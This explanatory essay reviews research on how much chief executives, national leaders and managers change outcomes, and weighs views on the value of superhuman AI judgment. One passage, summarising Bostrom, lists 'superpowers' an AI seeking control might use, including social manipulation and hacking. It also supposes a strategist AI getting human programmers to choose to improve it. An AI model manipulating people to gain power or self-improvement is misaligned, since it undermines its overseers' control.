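# How much better decision-makers change outcomes, and what that implies for AI

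## What a decision-maker effect is and how it is measured

Companies, laboratories and governments get different results under different people. Since the early 1970s, researchers have tried to measure how much of that difference is due to the people themselves, asking how much the result would change if someone better replaced the person in charge. The answer is relevant to how boards set pay and how voters judge governments. It also matters for artificial intelligence, because AI systems may become better than any person at the decisions these people make, and the record of stronger and weaker human decision-makers is the closest available evidence of how much that would change results.

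Judgment, as used here, is skill at choosing what to do when nobody can check the right answer in advance, as when a chief executive decides whether to buy a rival company. It does not include speed, effort or hours worked. A decision-maker effect is the part of an outcome that would change if a different person held the post and all else stayed the same. This is broader than judgment, since a new person also brings new energy, contacts and tastes. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tracked executives as they moved between firms and left open whether the differences they found came from preferences, skill or opinions. Most of the evidence likewise measures the effect of the whole person, and the share due to judgment is unknown.

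Researchers state the size of the effect in two ways. The variance share is the fraction of the variation in an outcome that they attribute to who was in charge. The one-standard-deviation effect is how much the outcome changes when a decision-maker one standard deviation better than average replaces an average one. On a bell curve, that decision-maker is better than about 84% of peers. The two measures can give very different impressions of the same facts, as the example below shows.

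Discretion is the freedom a decision-maker has to act, given laws, boards, rivals and resources. A gifted mayor with no control over the city's budget will have little effect on it. Jones (2008), in *National Leadership and Economic Growth*, similarly contrasts democratic leaders, who are constrained by other institutions, with autocrats, who mostly are not. The chance component is the variation in outcomes that neither the person nor the measured context explains. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) defines skill as a person's stable attributes and luck as randomness independent of them, and measures skill by how much the variance of outcomes shrinks once skill is known. In practice, observers have to infer skill from results, so they can easily mistake a run of luck for skill.

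### Three research designs

The oldest way to measure a decision-maker effect is to divide the variance in outcomes among several factors. A researcher collects many firms' results over many years, usually their return on assets (yearly profit divided by the value of everything the firm owns), and adds factors to a statistical model in a fixed order. Calendar year comes first, to absorb booms and recessions, followed by industry, the individual firm, and finally the executive. Each factor's share is the additional variance it explains. *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017) illustrates this with three imaginary executives whose circumstances all predict a performance of 6. One performs at about 6 throughout, and a sample of such executives would show almost no executive effect. The other two stay well above or well below 6 for their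 whole tenure, and a sample of executives like them would show a large effect.

When Quigley and Graffin entered the executives first instead of last, the executives' share rose from 18% to nearly 53%. The order matters this much because the effects of people, firms and industries overlap, and whichever is entered first is credited with the shared part. Published estimates for chief executives run from about 4% to above 20%, and much of the dispute concerns luck. In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) show that a naive split can credit leaders with variation they did not cause. They kept each American mayor's term at its true length but shuffled the order in which each city's mayors had served. The shuffled terms could not reflect the mayors' real influence, yet they still accounted for 61% of the variation in employment. That entire figure came from differences between cities,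 slow local trends and overfitting. Berry and Fowler therefore compare the real ordering with many shuffled ones, and credit leaders only when the real ordering fits better.

A second approach follows people who move between posts, because no statistical method can fully separate a manager's effect from the firm's if the manager never leaves. Bertrand and Schoar explain this with dividends. They first estimate how much each firm would pay its shareholders in a given year, based on its own average, the year and its earnings. Then they test whether unexpectedly high or low payouts follow the manager from one firm to the next. Their sample held about 600 firms and slightly over 500 managers who had spent at least three years in each of two firms. As a check, they pretended that each manager had joined the second firm three years early. The link between the two firms nearly vanished, which suggests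 that the policies changed only when the manager arrived.

Bertrand and Schoar do not claim to have measured causes, because firms choose whom to hire and may hire an acquisitive manager when they already plan to make acquisitions. A more basic worry is that Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, repeated the analysis with managers' spells at firms assigned at random and got results generally as strong as the real ones. Studies inside a single company avoid some of these problems. Metcalfe, Sollaci and Syverson (2023), in *Managers and Productivity in Retail*, followed store managers within two large retailers, where head office sets prices, branding and most management practices for every store. The manager and the location are therefore more plausible explanations for differences between stores, and managers' moves between stores help separate the two.

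Natural experiments deal most directly with the problem of who gets chosen, and when. A natural experiment is an event that changes who decides for reasons unrelated to performance. Countries tend to remove leaders when the economy is weak, so growth may pick up under the successor whoever that is. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, got around this by studying national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. They left out assassinations, which may be a response to conditions in the country, and had 57 deaths with usable growth data. For each death they compared average growth in the years before with average growth in the years after. If leaders make no difference, the gap between the two averages should be no larger than ordinary fluctuation produces. In symbols, the variance of that gap is

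2σ²/T + 2θ²(1 − ρ)

where σ is the year-to-year noise in growth, T the number of years averaged on each side, θ the one-standard-deviation effect of a leader, and ρ the correlation in quality between a leader and the successor. Without leader effects θ is zero and only the first term remains. Any excess is evidence of leadership, and its size gives an estimate of θ. Economists have used the deaths of leading scientists in a similar way.

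A study's design can determine whether it finds an effect. *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) found no unusual shifts in company policy after chief executives left for reasons outside the firm's control, but large shifts after other departures. Boards often change the person and the plan together, so pooling all departures attributes the effects of both to the person. Natural experiments also have drawbacks. Deaths in office are rare, and a sudden death may disrupt a government or firm whatever the quality of the successor, a concern Berry and Fowler raise about studies of leader deaths.

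### A worked example

Suppose that return on assets varies across firm-years (one firm in one year) with a standard deviation of 10 points. That is a realistic figure. In Quigley and Graffin's sample of American companies it was 13.7 points with the most extreme results included and 7.6 points without them. Suppose also that the true variance share of chief executives is 4%. Variances of independent causes add up and standard deviations do not, so the calculation has to go through variances:

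- Total variance: 10² = 100
- The executives' part: 4% of 100 = 4
- One-standard-deviation effect: √4 = 2 points of return on assets
- For a firm with $10 billion of assets: 2% of $10 billion = $200 million a year

A 4% share of variance can amount to $200 million a year because the size of the effect depends on the square root of the share. A variance share of 0.04 corresponds to 0.2 of a standard deviation in the outcome. The average return in Quigley and Graffin's sample was about 4%, so a firm of this size earning the average makes around $400 million, and the better executive adds half as much again. A share four times as large, 16%, would only double the effect, to 4 percentage points. Readers should check whether a study reports a share of variance or a ratio of standard deviations. Berry and Fowler put the "proportion of variation" in economic growth due to national leaders at 24%,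 then multiply it by a standard deviation of 6 points to get an effect of about 1.5 points. Used that way, the 24% is a ratio of standard deviations, and the matching variance share is only about 6%.

So far the example has assumed that the true share is known. Now add luck. Let luck have a standard deviation of 8 points in any one year, a variance of 64, which leaves 32 of the original 100 for year, industry and firm. Let each executive serve four years. Good and bad years partly cancel in a four-year average:

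- Variance of luck in the average: 64 / 4 = 16
- Standard deviation of luck in the average: √16 = 4 points, twice the true effect
- Variance of the observed differences between executives: 4 + 16 = 20
- Real part of the observed differences: 4 / 20 = one fifth

The last line is a standard formula, the signal variance divided by the sum of the signal and noise variances (Hull and Kolesár, 2026, *Shrink Responsibly*). Multiplying a decision-maker's record by this ratio gives the best estimate of their effect. If an executive's firm did 5 points better over four years than its circumstances predicted, the best estimate is that the executive is 1 point better than average and the other 4 points were probably luck.

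Taking the records at face value is worse than ignoring them. The raw four-year average typically misses an executive's true effect by 4 points, while assuming that every executive is exactly average typically misses by only 2. Discounting each record to a fifth of its face value reduces the typical error to about 1.8, a small gain for four years of data. If ability and luck both follow bell curves, then of any two executives, the one with the better record is actually better about 65% of the time. It would take 16 years in the post for skill to contribute as much to the record as luck. These figures assume that one year's luck is independent of the next. When luck persists, as in a long commodity boom, averaging removes less of it.

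A careless variance split would be wrong by the same factor. It would count all the variance of executives' tenure averages, 20 out of 100, as the executives' effect, and so could give a share of 20% when the true share is 4%.

The numbers in the example are invented, but those for national economies are similar. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) use a leader effect of about 1.5 percentage points of annual growth and yearly noise of about 5 points. They conclude that the average growth rate during a leader's tenure should be shrunk by a factor of six, and that the unshrunk average is a worse guide than assuming all leaders are the same.

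Researchers can still learn how much decision-makers differ as a group. With enough executives, they can estimate the observed variance, 20, and the part due to noise, 16, and subtract the noise, as Hull and Kolesár recommend. This leaves a variance of 4, or a standard deviation of 2 points. Researchers can be confident in that estimate and still have little idea which executives are the good ones.

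### The problem of selected samples

Every design described above compares people who already had the job. Boards, parties and electorates had screened out most people who would have done it badly. Those who remain may differ little in ability, which would make the measured effect small even where ability matters enormously. Berry and Fowler say explicitly that finding no differences among sitting leaders would not mean that a random person could replace one without consequence. The same problem affects the formula for leader deaths. If successors closely resemble the leaders they replace, ρ is near 1, the second term disappears, and the test finds no effect however large θ may be. The problem is also well known in sport. *Ludometrics* (2018) reports that when only the very best players compete, luck mostly decides the games, however much skill they require, because the players are so alike.

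Studies of movers have a further selection problem, because they rely on managers who left a store. Metcalfe and colleagues point out that managers are more likely to leave a store when they and the store perform poorly together. Strong managers who leave therefore tend to come from weak stores, since those in strong stores are more likely to stay. Strong managers then appear to be matched with weak stores even if the company as a whole has no such pattern.

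A measured effect is therefore the product of how much ability changes outcomes and how much ability varies among the people who get the post. The 2 points in the example could come from a large effect of ability and a narrow spread. If executives vary only a third as much as the wider pool of people who might have been appointed, and outcomes improve with ability in a straight line, then one standard deviation in the wider pool would make a difference of 6 points. But the same 2 points could equally come from a wide spread and an effect of ability that has already begun to flatten at the top. It is also unclear how narrow the spread is. Boards choose largely on track records, and if only a fifth of the differences between records is real, their screening may be fairly weak.

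The distinction hardly matters for people within the usual range, because both accounts predict the same 2 points. It matters a great deal for superhuman judgment, meaning judgment better than that of the best human in the same position with the same information. If gains rise in a straight line with ability, a decision-maker five standard deviations above the average executive would add 10 points, or $1 billion a year at the firm in the example. If gains flatten, the increase could be a small fraction of that. No executive, leader or store manager in these studies was anywhere near that far above average, so choosing between the two accounts requires other evidence about how outcomes respond to ability.

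## Three views of what better judgment is worth

Writers on AI disagree about whether gains keep rising once ability passes the human range. Some expect better judgment to have a large effect on the world. Others expect improvements in judgment to stop helping soon after the human level, because the world is too unpredictable. A third group expects most of AI's gains to come from quantity, low cost and the handling of data, whether or not AI ever becomes wiser than the best human. Nearly all of them write about intelligence in general, which includes skills such as proving theorems, where other people can check the answer. Their arguments therefore apply only partly to judgment.

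Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a way to frame the question that people who hold any of the three views can accept. In an October 2024 essay, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he borrows the economist's idea of a marginal return, which is the extra output from one more unit of an input while the other inputs stay fixed. If an air force has 100 planes and 80 pilots, each of the next 20 pilots puts another plane in the air, but a twenty-first adds nothing until the air force buys more planes. Amodei suggests treating intelligence the same way and asking "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?"

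The value of better judgment can differ from task to task and change over time. Amodei expects other inputs to severely limit what intelligence can achieve at first, and to limit it less as intelligence finds ways around them, though it cannot get around the laws of physics. People who expect intelligence to achieve far more or far less than this can still ask what better judgment is worth for a given task.

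### Better judgment as a large lever

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that humans dominate the Earth because their brains have a slightly wider set of faculties than those of other animals. A mind well beyond the human level could therefore be extremely powerful. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would matter most to an AI seeking control: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Strategizing is the closest to judgment. Bostrom describes it as planning, forecasting and setting priorities to reach distant goals, including against intelligent opponents.

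Bostrom defines a system as having one of these superpowers only if it is substantially better at the task than the rest of civilization combined, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. A system with one superpower could use it to acquire others. For example, a superb strategist that could not write software might get human programmers to choose it as the project they improve. Bostrom is wary of putting numbers on any of this, and writes that if someone showed that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know what it could do.

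Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works out the reasoning about returns in more detail in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He treats intelligence as the ability to steer the future toward outcomes that rank high in some order of preference, across many domains and with little computation. A more intelligent agent can steer toward a smaller set of higher-ranked outcomes. By this definition, a chess player choosing a move and a chief executive choosing an acquisition use the same general ability.

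One part of the case is that human ability covers a narrow range. Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* places the village idiot and Einstein almost on top of each other on a scale of intelligence that also includes mice and chimpanzees and continues far to the right. In everyday life, those two people seem to mark the ends of the scale, but both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and their genetic differences are minor at most. When Yudkowsky showed a diagram of this scale at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disagreed and said Einstein should be far off to the right. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* explains that some people conclude from the narrow range that AI will need little extra development to get from the bottom of it to the top. A narrow range also implies that every executive and head of government on record comes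 from one short stretch of the scale. If small steps along that stretch already change results, a much longer step might change them far more.

There would also have to be room for improvement above the human level, and Yudkowsky thinks there is plenty. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does within a second involves at most about a hundred sequential steps. Evolution shaped human brains mainly for making simple tools and outwitting other people, but people now use them to do physics and write software. He sees no reason why better minds should suddenly become much harder to build just past the level humans happened to reach.

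Yudkowsky's main evidence that returns have not flattened so far comes from human evolution. The brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to other uses, such as the immune system. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking brought little extra advantage, natural selection would favor using the freed energy elsewhere, and brains would shrink. Instead, the brains of human ancestors grew, and modern human brains are about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that better thinking kept bringing advantages, and that larger brains kept producing it. He also sees no sign in the fossil record that each new improvement took ten times as long as the one before.

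The mathematics of natural selection adds to the argument. A mutation that raises its bearer's fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to the whole population. When it does spread, it takes about

2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations

where *N* is the size of the population. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 1% advantage has a 2% chance of spreading and needs about 2,300 generations. With a 0.1% advantage, the chance falls to 0.2% and the time rises to about 23,000 generations, which is more than half a million years. If each improvement to the brain had brought much less advantage than the last, human evolution would have slowed to a crawl. Yudkowsky does allow for one complication. The advantage in these formulas is reproductive success, and if people competed to mate with whoever seemed cleverest, a tiny gain in ability could have earned a large reward in offspring.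 An AI working on a scientific problem would get no such bonus.

Someone could object that the leap from chimpanzees to humans came mostly from language and writing, which let knowledge build up across people and generations, and that a species can make this leap only once. If so, bigger or better brains explain little of the human advantage. Yudkowsky accepts that humans have crossed thresholds of this kind but doubts that they are all in the past. He suggests that humanity may be only 1% of the way past the communication threshold, since people still pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and years of schooling, whereas AIs could copy skills directly from one to another.

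Compounding is another part of the case. Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, whose output depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For AI, *k* is how much further improvement each unit of improvement makes possible. If *k* is 0.9, 100 units of improvement lead to 90 more, then 81, and the total never exceeds 1,000. If *k* is 1.1, each round is larger than the last, and the fiftieth is more than 100 times the size of the first. A small difference in *k* can therefore determine whether improvement dies out or keeps growing. The first pile to sustain a reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of just 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

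Yudkowsky also describes a case in which AI's self-improvement stalls. If an AI gets back only the logarithm of the work it puts in, 1,000 units of work return about 6.91 units. Reinvesting those raises the return to about 6.915, and later rounds add almost nothing. Chess programs show something like this pattern, since multiplying their computing power by a constant factor adds only a constant amount to their playing strength. But better methods have improved chess programs faster than better hardware has, and Yudkowsky expects AI's gains to come mainly from methods too. He also expects AI's growth to be much steeper than anything in human history, because an AI could use its discoveries to redesign itself, while people have never been able to redesign their own brains. In this loop, judgment would be the skill of choosing which improvements to attempt.

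Finally, Yudkowsky illustrates the effect of scale with an innovation that costs $1 million and improves all of a company's processes by 1%. It is a terrible investment for a $10 million company and a great one for a $1 billion company. If the gain is 1% of the company's size, the smaller company gains $100,000 and the larger one $10 million. Strategic decisions are similar, because finding a good answer may take about as much effort for a workshop as for a multinational. Better judgment would then be worth most in the people who control the most, even if it improved their results by only a percent or two.

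Yudkowsky doubts that adding more people can make up for a lack of ability. His example is a 1999 game that Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played over the internet against a "World Team". More than 50,000 people took part at least once, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and several strong young players coordinated them. Together they played far better than their best members could have alone, but Kasparov still won, after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which he said substantially weakens the example. He draws a similar lesson from science, where his rough impression is that real progress has not sped up in proportion to the growing number of scientists.

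### Extra judgment soon stops paying

In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in detail that superhuman ability would add little to strategic decisions. They assume that AI will one day far outperform all humans in many fields, and that some AI systems will be able to carry out plans lasting years. They deny only that such systems would have a large advantage over humans at setting long-term strategy.

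Barak and Edelman distinguish two kinds of work. An engineer or a programmer produces something that other people can evaluate on its own merits. For example, an engineer can test a bridge design for strength before anyone builds it. The leader of a company or a country chooses a strategy, which nobody can assess with confidence until its results are known. This is close to the distinction between judgment and other skills. They argue that extra ability is worth much less in leaders than in engineers.

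Their reasoning is about forecasting, since choosing a strategy means predicting its consequences. Forecasts become less certain the further ahead they reach. At first, more skill helps a lot, because predicting next week takes more data and better methods than predicting tomorrow. But companies and countries consist of many people reacting to one another, and small differences now can grow into large ones later. Barak and Edelman call such systems chaotic, in a loose sense, and say many become unpredictable beyond some point in the future.

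A simple calculation shows why ability buys so little near that horizon. Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and that the forecast becomes useless once the error is as large as the ordinary variation in whatever is being forecast. The extra time gained by starting with a smaller error is

doubling time × log₂(factor by which the starting error shrinks)

Measuring today's conditions 1,000 times more accurately therefore extends the forecast by about 20 days, and a million times more accurately by about 40. These numbers are invented, but wherever errors grow exponentially, each extra day of forecast takes a constant multiple of the effort that the previous day took.

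Past a certain horizon, simple rules predict as well as sophisticated ones. The best forecast of the weather on a particular day next year is the average for that date, which anyone can look up. The skill needed for the best possible forecast therefore rises with the length of the forecast, up to a point, and then falls. Barak and Edelman cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting and advises forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions too murky for any method, because effort helps most on those in between. Barak and Edelman place engineering, law and medicine in this middle zone and chief executives and politicians beyond it, and argue that the test scores of people in these jobs fit the pattern.

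Barak and Edelman conclude that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive, whose advantage over a human would be "much more muted, if any". Elaborate plans of moves and countermoves, which they call "three-dimensional chess", work in board games where the rules are fixed and every piece is visible, but in business and politics unexpected events would soon make such plans obsolete. For them, the relevant comparison is between an AI strategist and human leaders who have AI engineers and advisers of their own. They do not rule out an AI with superhuman gut feeling, able to make hugely successful choices for reasons it cannot explain, but they found no evidence of this ability in the AI of 2022.

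They also argue from history. By their rough estimate, the world economy has grown about 10,000-fold since the scientific revolution, and people did this with much the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors. They say Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and could build on more earlier work, and he did not need to be any smarter. In their view, individual intelligence has not been what held humanity back since the invention of language.

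François Chollet, an AI researcher who specializes in measuring what AI systems can do, expects a ceiling for a different reason. "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound," he wrote in March 2026, in posts that the economist Noah Smith quotes in the newsletter Noahpinion. Chollet writes that many people instead imagine intelligence as a quantity like height, which could in principle increase forever. He compares making a mind more intelligent to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further polishing hardly changes it.

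A conversion ratio measures output per unit of input. For a decision-maker, it might be the share of useful conclusions they draw out of all those the available information supports, which can't exceed 100%. If the best humans already draw 80%, a perfect mind could do only 25% better with the same information. If they draw 1%, it could do 100 times as well. Chollet's argument therefore depends on how close people are to the limit. He thinks smart individuals are just short of it, and that AI will also have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he says people can get most of those advantages by using computers and other tools.

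Smith had suggested something similar a year before Chollet's posts: humans may be highly specialized at finding patterns in sparse data and turning them into intuition and judgment, and may already be close to the theoretical maximum. Smith writes that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when talking about mathematics, but sounds like a fairly smart, normal person when talking about where to have lunch. AI might surpass Tao at mathematics without ever giving much better advice about lunch than a thoughtful human. Smith also quotes the investor Clifford Sosin, who thinks the limit is "contact with reality". Better reasoning can fill the gaps between known facts, especially in well-behaved fields such as mathematics and coding, but it cannot supply new facts. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this kind of limit to apply to political forecasting.

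### Gains from quantity, cheapness and data

In the 2026 Noahpinion essay that quotes Chollet and Sosin, Smith treats a ceiling on intelligence near the human level as an open possibility and asks what AI would still be worth if there were one. When he wrote, AI had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, and by his account machines were now smarter than people. Yet most people were living much as before, and productivity growth was decent but not spectacular. Smith thinks AI could still produce huge gains in three ways that do not require it to be much wiser than a human.

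One route is to copy AI. Birth rates limit the number of human minds, and nobody knows how to raise those rates substantially. AI is a form of physical capital, so a society can have more of it by building more data centers and running more copies. Smith compares this to discovering a way to manufacture more land in any city. Robots would extend these gains to physical work, and because a data center can control a robot remotely, a machine the size of an ant could draw on a computer the size of a football field. Each person would direct an army of intelligent machines. Smith calls this another industrial revolution, and says it has very little to do with whether AI would beat a human in a contest of intelligence.

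Copying an AI could also spread good judgment, even if the AI made no better decisions than a good human executive could. In the firm with $10 billion of assets, an executive one standard deviation better than average added $200 million a year, but such a person can run only one firm. If an AI had the same ability, copies of it could run 100 firms of that size and add $20 billion a year, provided the firms did not gain at one another's expense.

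Another route is through tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use but can't write down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimeter tall. According to Smith, nobody fully knows how Zeiss does it, not even its employees. The knowledge consists of many small techniques spread across many employees, and if one of them could explain it all, a competitor would already have paid that person for the explanation. Chinese refiners of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, have built up a similar advantage over four decades.

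Smith suggests that American refiners could catch up by recording everything their workers do, with smart glasses, gloves and sensors throughout the plant. An AI could combine the recordings and propose small changes to the process. Many would fail, but the refiners could quickly adopt the ones that worked and start another round. The AI would need to process a great deal of data very fast, but it could rely on trial results in place of much of the judgment it would otherwise need. Firms that lag behind could catch up sooner, and leading firms could improve their processes faster. Smith also warns that firms may have less reason to invent techniques if rivals can copy them more easily.

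The remaining route is scientific. For decades, researchers tried to reduce human language to simple laws and made little progress. Then language models learned to write like people, although no one can fully explain how they do it. Smith calls patterns like those in language "cloud laws" because they are regular enough for technology to exploit but too diffuse and complicated for one person to grasp or explain to another. He wonders whether plasma, turbulence, economies and political systems might follow such laws too.

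If they do, Smith argues, Chollet is wrong to think that groups of people with ordinary computers could nearly match AI at science. People working together have to break a pattern into pieces that each of them can understand and put into words, while a computer can work with the whole pattern at once. Smith treats this as an advantage in handling data, separate from raw intelligence. For a decision-maker, though, the distinction may not matter. An AI that found hidden regularities in how economies respond to policy, and chose policies accordingly, would make better decisions than the best human with the same data.

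### Where the three views part

These writers disagree about how much people differ in ability. Yudkowsky thinks the whole human range is tiny and Hofstadter thinks it is wide, but they may be disagreeing mostly about units. We could say that Einstein's brain was only slightly better than average and that small improvements in brains have enormous effects, or that his brain was vastly better and that effects are proportional to ability. Both accounts describe the same physicist and the same discoveries. AI Impacts likewise notes that cognitive performance is hard to put on a scale. It is easier to measure how much results change when one person replaces another, and large changes would fit the view of judgment as a lever. Barak and Edelman doubt that talent for leadership is as measurable or as transferable as talent for chess, and give the example of Steve Jobs, who had great success at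 Apple and much less at NeXT, another computer company. Smith's first two routes would work whichever side is right.

Even large differences among people would not show what happens above the level of the best of them. Yudkowsky expects returns to continue because they continued throughout human evolution. But the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, points out that a much larger increase in brain size came before humans appeared and brought no comparable gain in power. He asks whether a supercomputer might be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse, with a much bigger brain but without control of the planet.

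Barak and Edelman use an idea from computer science. Once a computer passes a modest threshold of complexity, it can run any program that any other computer can, and after that its total resources matter more than the sophistication of its parts. They suggest that humans, linked by language and the internet, have passed a similar threshold. In 2013, Yudkowsky argued against a related idea from a Greg Egan novel, that a mind at the human level can already think about anything thinkable. In his view, what a mind could do in principle is a poor guide to what it can do in practice. With endless time and paper, a person who cannot learn linear algebra could simulate the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann by hand and still not understand linear algebra.

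The value of better judgment may depend most on how predictable the world is. If Barak and Edelman are right, the best human strategists are already near the limit of how well anyone can predict distant events. If social systems follow Smith's cloud laws, some of what looks like noise is a pattern that people cannot see, and the limit is higher. Some things also stay predictable for a long time, such as trends in economic growth and technology. Barak and Edelman accept this, but think a simple rule of thumb captures the predictable part about as well as a complex model.

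It is also unclear how much prediction good judgment requires. A chief executive who can change course every month does not need to foresee the next ten years, and may do well by noticing mistakes early and keeping options open. Even in a chaotic world, better judgment could then help through a long series of short-range decisions. How much it could help depends on how often leaders can reverse their decisions. A company can change a price within days but may need years to undo a merger.

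The views also differ on what else limits results. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive simulator of Amodei's argument, lists five constraints: experiments take time, some problems need data nobody has yet, some systems are inherently complex, people may resist change or have to stay involved, and physical laws set hard limits. Smith's copies and robots would relieve some shortages by adding workers and machines, but would do less about slow experiments or reluctant regulators. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Smith quotes, blames governance and other frictions for AI's slow economic effect so far.

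Yudkowsky proposes identifying the scarce input in a field by whether its equipment runs around the clock. Particle accelerators and space telescopes do, because time on them limits progress in their fields. Most other laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep, which suggests that researchers' thinking is the bottleneck in most of science. If AI removed that bottleneck, instruments would become the scarce input, and a sensible laboratory would spend its money on faster ones. Progress might still be slow for a while, because building instruments takes longer than improving software. Yudkowsky points out that astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time. Thinking better might still help them choose what to observe.

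## How much of a company's results comes from its chief executive

Barak and Edelman chose the chief executive as their main example of a job in which extra ability soon stops improving results. Their view would be weaker if companies' results depended heavily on which human was chief executive. Researchers have been measuring this for more than fifty years, and their estimates of the chief executive's share of the variance in profits range from nearly zero to almost 40%. Many of the studies use the same databases of American companies, so most of the disagreement comes from their methods.

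The earliest of these studies, Lieberson and O'Connor's *Leadership and Organizational Performance* (1972), covered 167 large American companies in 13 industries from 1946 to 1965. After allowing for the calendar year, the industry and each company's own average over the whole period, it found that changes of leader were associated with 14.5% of the variance in return on sales (profit as a share of revenue). The share was much larger in soaps and toiletries than in shipbuilding. Hambrick and Quigley's *Toward more accurate contextualization of the CEO effect on firm performance* (2014) lists later American studies that used similar controls. Those studies' estimates of the executive's share ranged from 8.7% to 31.6%, and were usually between 10% and 20%.

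### What each method credits to the executive

Hambrick and Quigley think the older studies gave executives too little credit, because a company's long-run average includes the executive's own results. They imagine a company with three chief executives over 20 years. The first serves five years and earns a 4% return on assets every year. The second serves ten years and earns 8%, and the third serves five years and earns 4% again. The company's average is 6%, so the usual method credits the second executive with only the 2 points above that average, although she raised the return from 4% to 8%. If her improvement had lasted through her successor's five years, the average would have been 7% and she would have received only 1 point of credit. Louis Gerstner, whom many people credit with saving IBM, scores as a poor chief executive by the usual method.

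Hambrick and Quigley's alternative, "CEO in Context", compares executives with the situation they inherited. In place of the company's long-run average, it uses the company's return on assets in the two years before the executive arrived and its stock market valuation relative to its industry at that time. It also recalculates the industry's profitability each year, excluding the executive's own company. They applied this method and two older ones to the same 315 companies and 830 chief executives. Executives accounted for 16.3% of the variance in return on assets when entered last in the traditional sequence, 20.4% in a multilevel model (explained below) and 38.5% with CEO in Context.

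Most of the increase came from variance that the traditional method assigns to the company, whose share fell from 29.8% to 12.1%. Some of that variance probably does belong to executives, as the three-executive example suggests, but some does not. For example, a company with a valuable patent might earn 12% under any executive. High profits usually fall back toward the average, so a model based on inherited profits might predict 8% for the next executive. It would then attribute the 4-point difference to that executive, even though the executive changed nothing.

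Hambrick and Quigley checked their method, CEO in Context, against the expectation that executives matter more in industries that give them more discretion. The share it attributes to the chief executive rises from 28.3% in low-discretion industries to 35.0% in the middle group and 42.4% in high-discretion ones. The older methods put the middle group lowest. This is reasonable support for the method, though industries that give executives more freedom may also expose them to more luck.

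The method also fits a separate number for each of 830 executives, and some of those numbers will reflect noise. The standard correction for the number of variables reduces 38.5% to about 30%. Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023), in *The “CEO in context” technique revisited*, applied the same kind of correction to a sample seven times as large and got about a third. They also found that the executive's share tends to be smaller where tenures are longer. Luck would produce that pattern, because good and bad years partly cancel over a long tenure.

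Executives may also matter more than they used to. American chief executives were fairly anonymous in the 1950s, but by the 1990s some were celebrities. Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the "CEO effect" increased in recent decades?*, used 60 years of data on 1,015 companies to examine whether the job itself had become more influential. Few companies used the title "chief executive officer" before the mid-1970s, so they had to work out who held the job. Lieberson and O'Connor had dealt with the same problem by counting a new leader whenever either the president or the chairman changed, which Quigley and Hambrick think introduced considerable error.

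In the multilevel model, chief executives' share of the variance in return on assets rose from 13.8% in 1950–1969 to 17.8% in 1970–1989 and 22.9% in 1990–2009. The traditional method gave lower figures but the same trend, from 7.8% to 15.7%. By that method, the industry's share of the variance in return on sales fell from 38.7% to 3.7% over the same decades. Quigley and Hambrick attribute the growing effect of chief executives to a wider choice of acceptable strategies, pay that rewards big risks, and shareholders who demand something new.

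But the unexplained share of the variance in return on assets also more than doubled, and the standard deviation of returns tripled, from 3.7 points to 11.6. If some of the added volatility lasted for several years at a time, part of the apparent growth in executives' influence could reflect a larger role for luck.

A high share also does not mean that executives are good at their jobs, because the effect covers unusually bad results as well as unusually good ones. Quigley, Chirico and Baù (2022) stress this in *Does the CEO effect on performance differ in private versus public firms?*, which found a larger effect in big private Swedish companies than in public ones.

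### Simulated firms in which executives do nothing

If executives had no influence and profits were pure luck, some executives would still end up with better records than others, and the traditional method would attribute the difference to them. To find out how large this error could be, *The use of variance decomposition in the investigation of CEO effects* (Fitza, 2014) kept the real list of companies, industries, years and executives but replaced every profit figure with a random number. The random numbers were independent of each other and had the same average and spread as real profits.

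Executives had no effect on results in these simulated firms, yet they statistically accounted for an average of 13.3% of the variance over 100 simulations. With real profits, the figure was 17.7%. Fitza concluded that only 3.9 to 5.0 of those 17.7 percentage points could clearly be distinguished from chance. By that estimate, 72% to 78% of the measured effect may be luck.

Quigley and Graffin repeated the exercise on a similar sample, without executives who had served only one year. They got 18.0% with real profits and 11.0% with random ones. The second number follows from simple counting. When a model fits pure noise, each extra variable explains, on average, one part in *n* of the variance, where *n* is the number of observations. Their sample had 3,627 executives at 1,399 companies and 20,348 firm-years:

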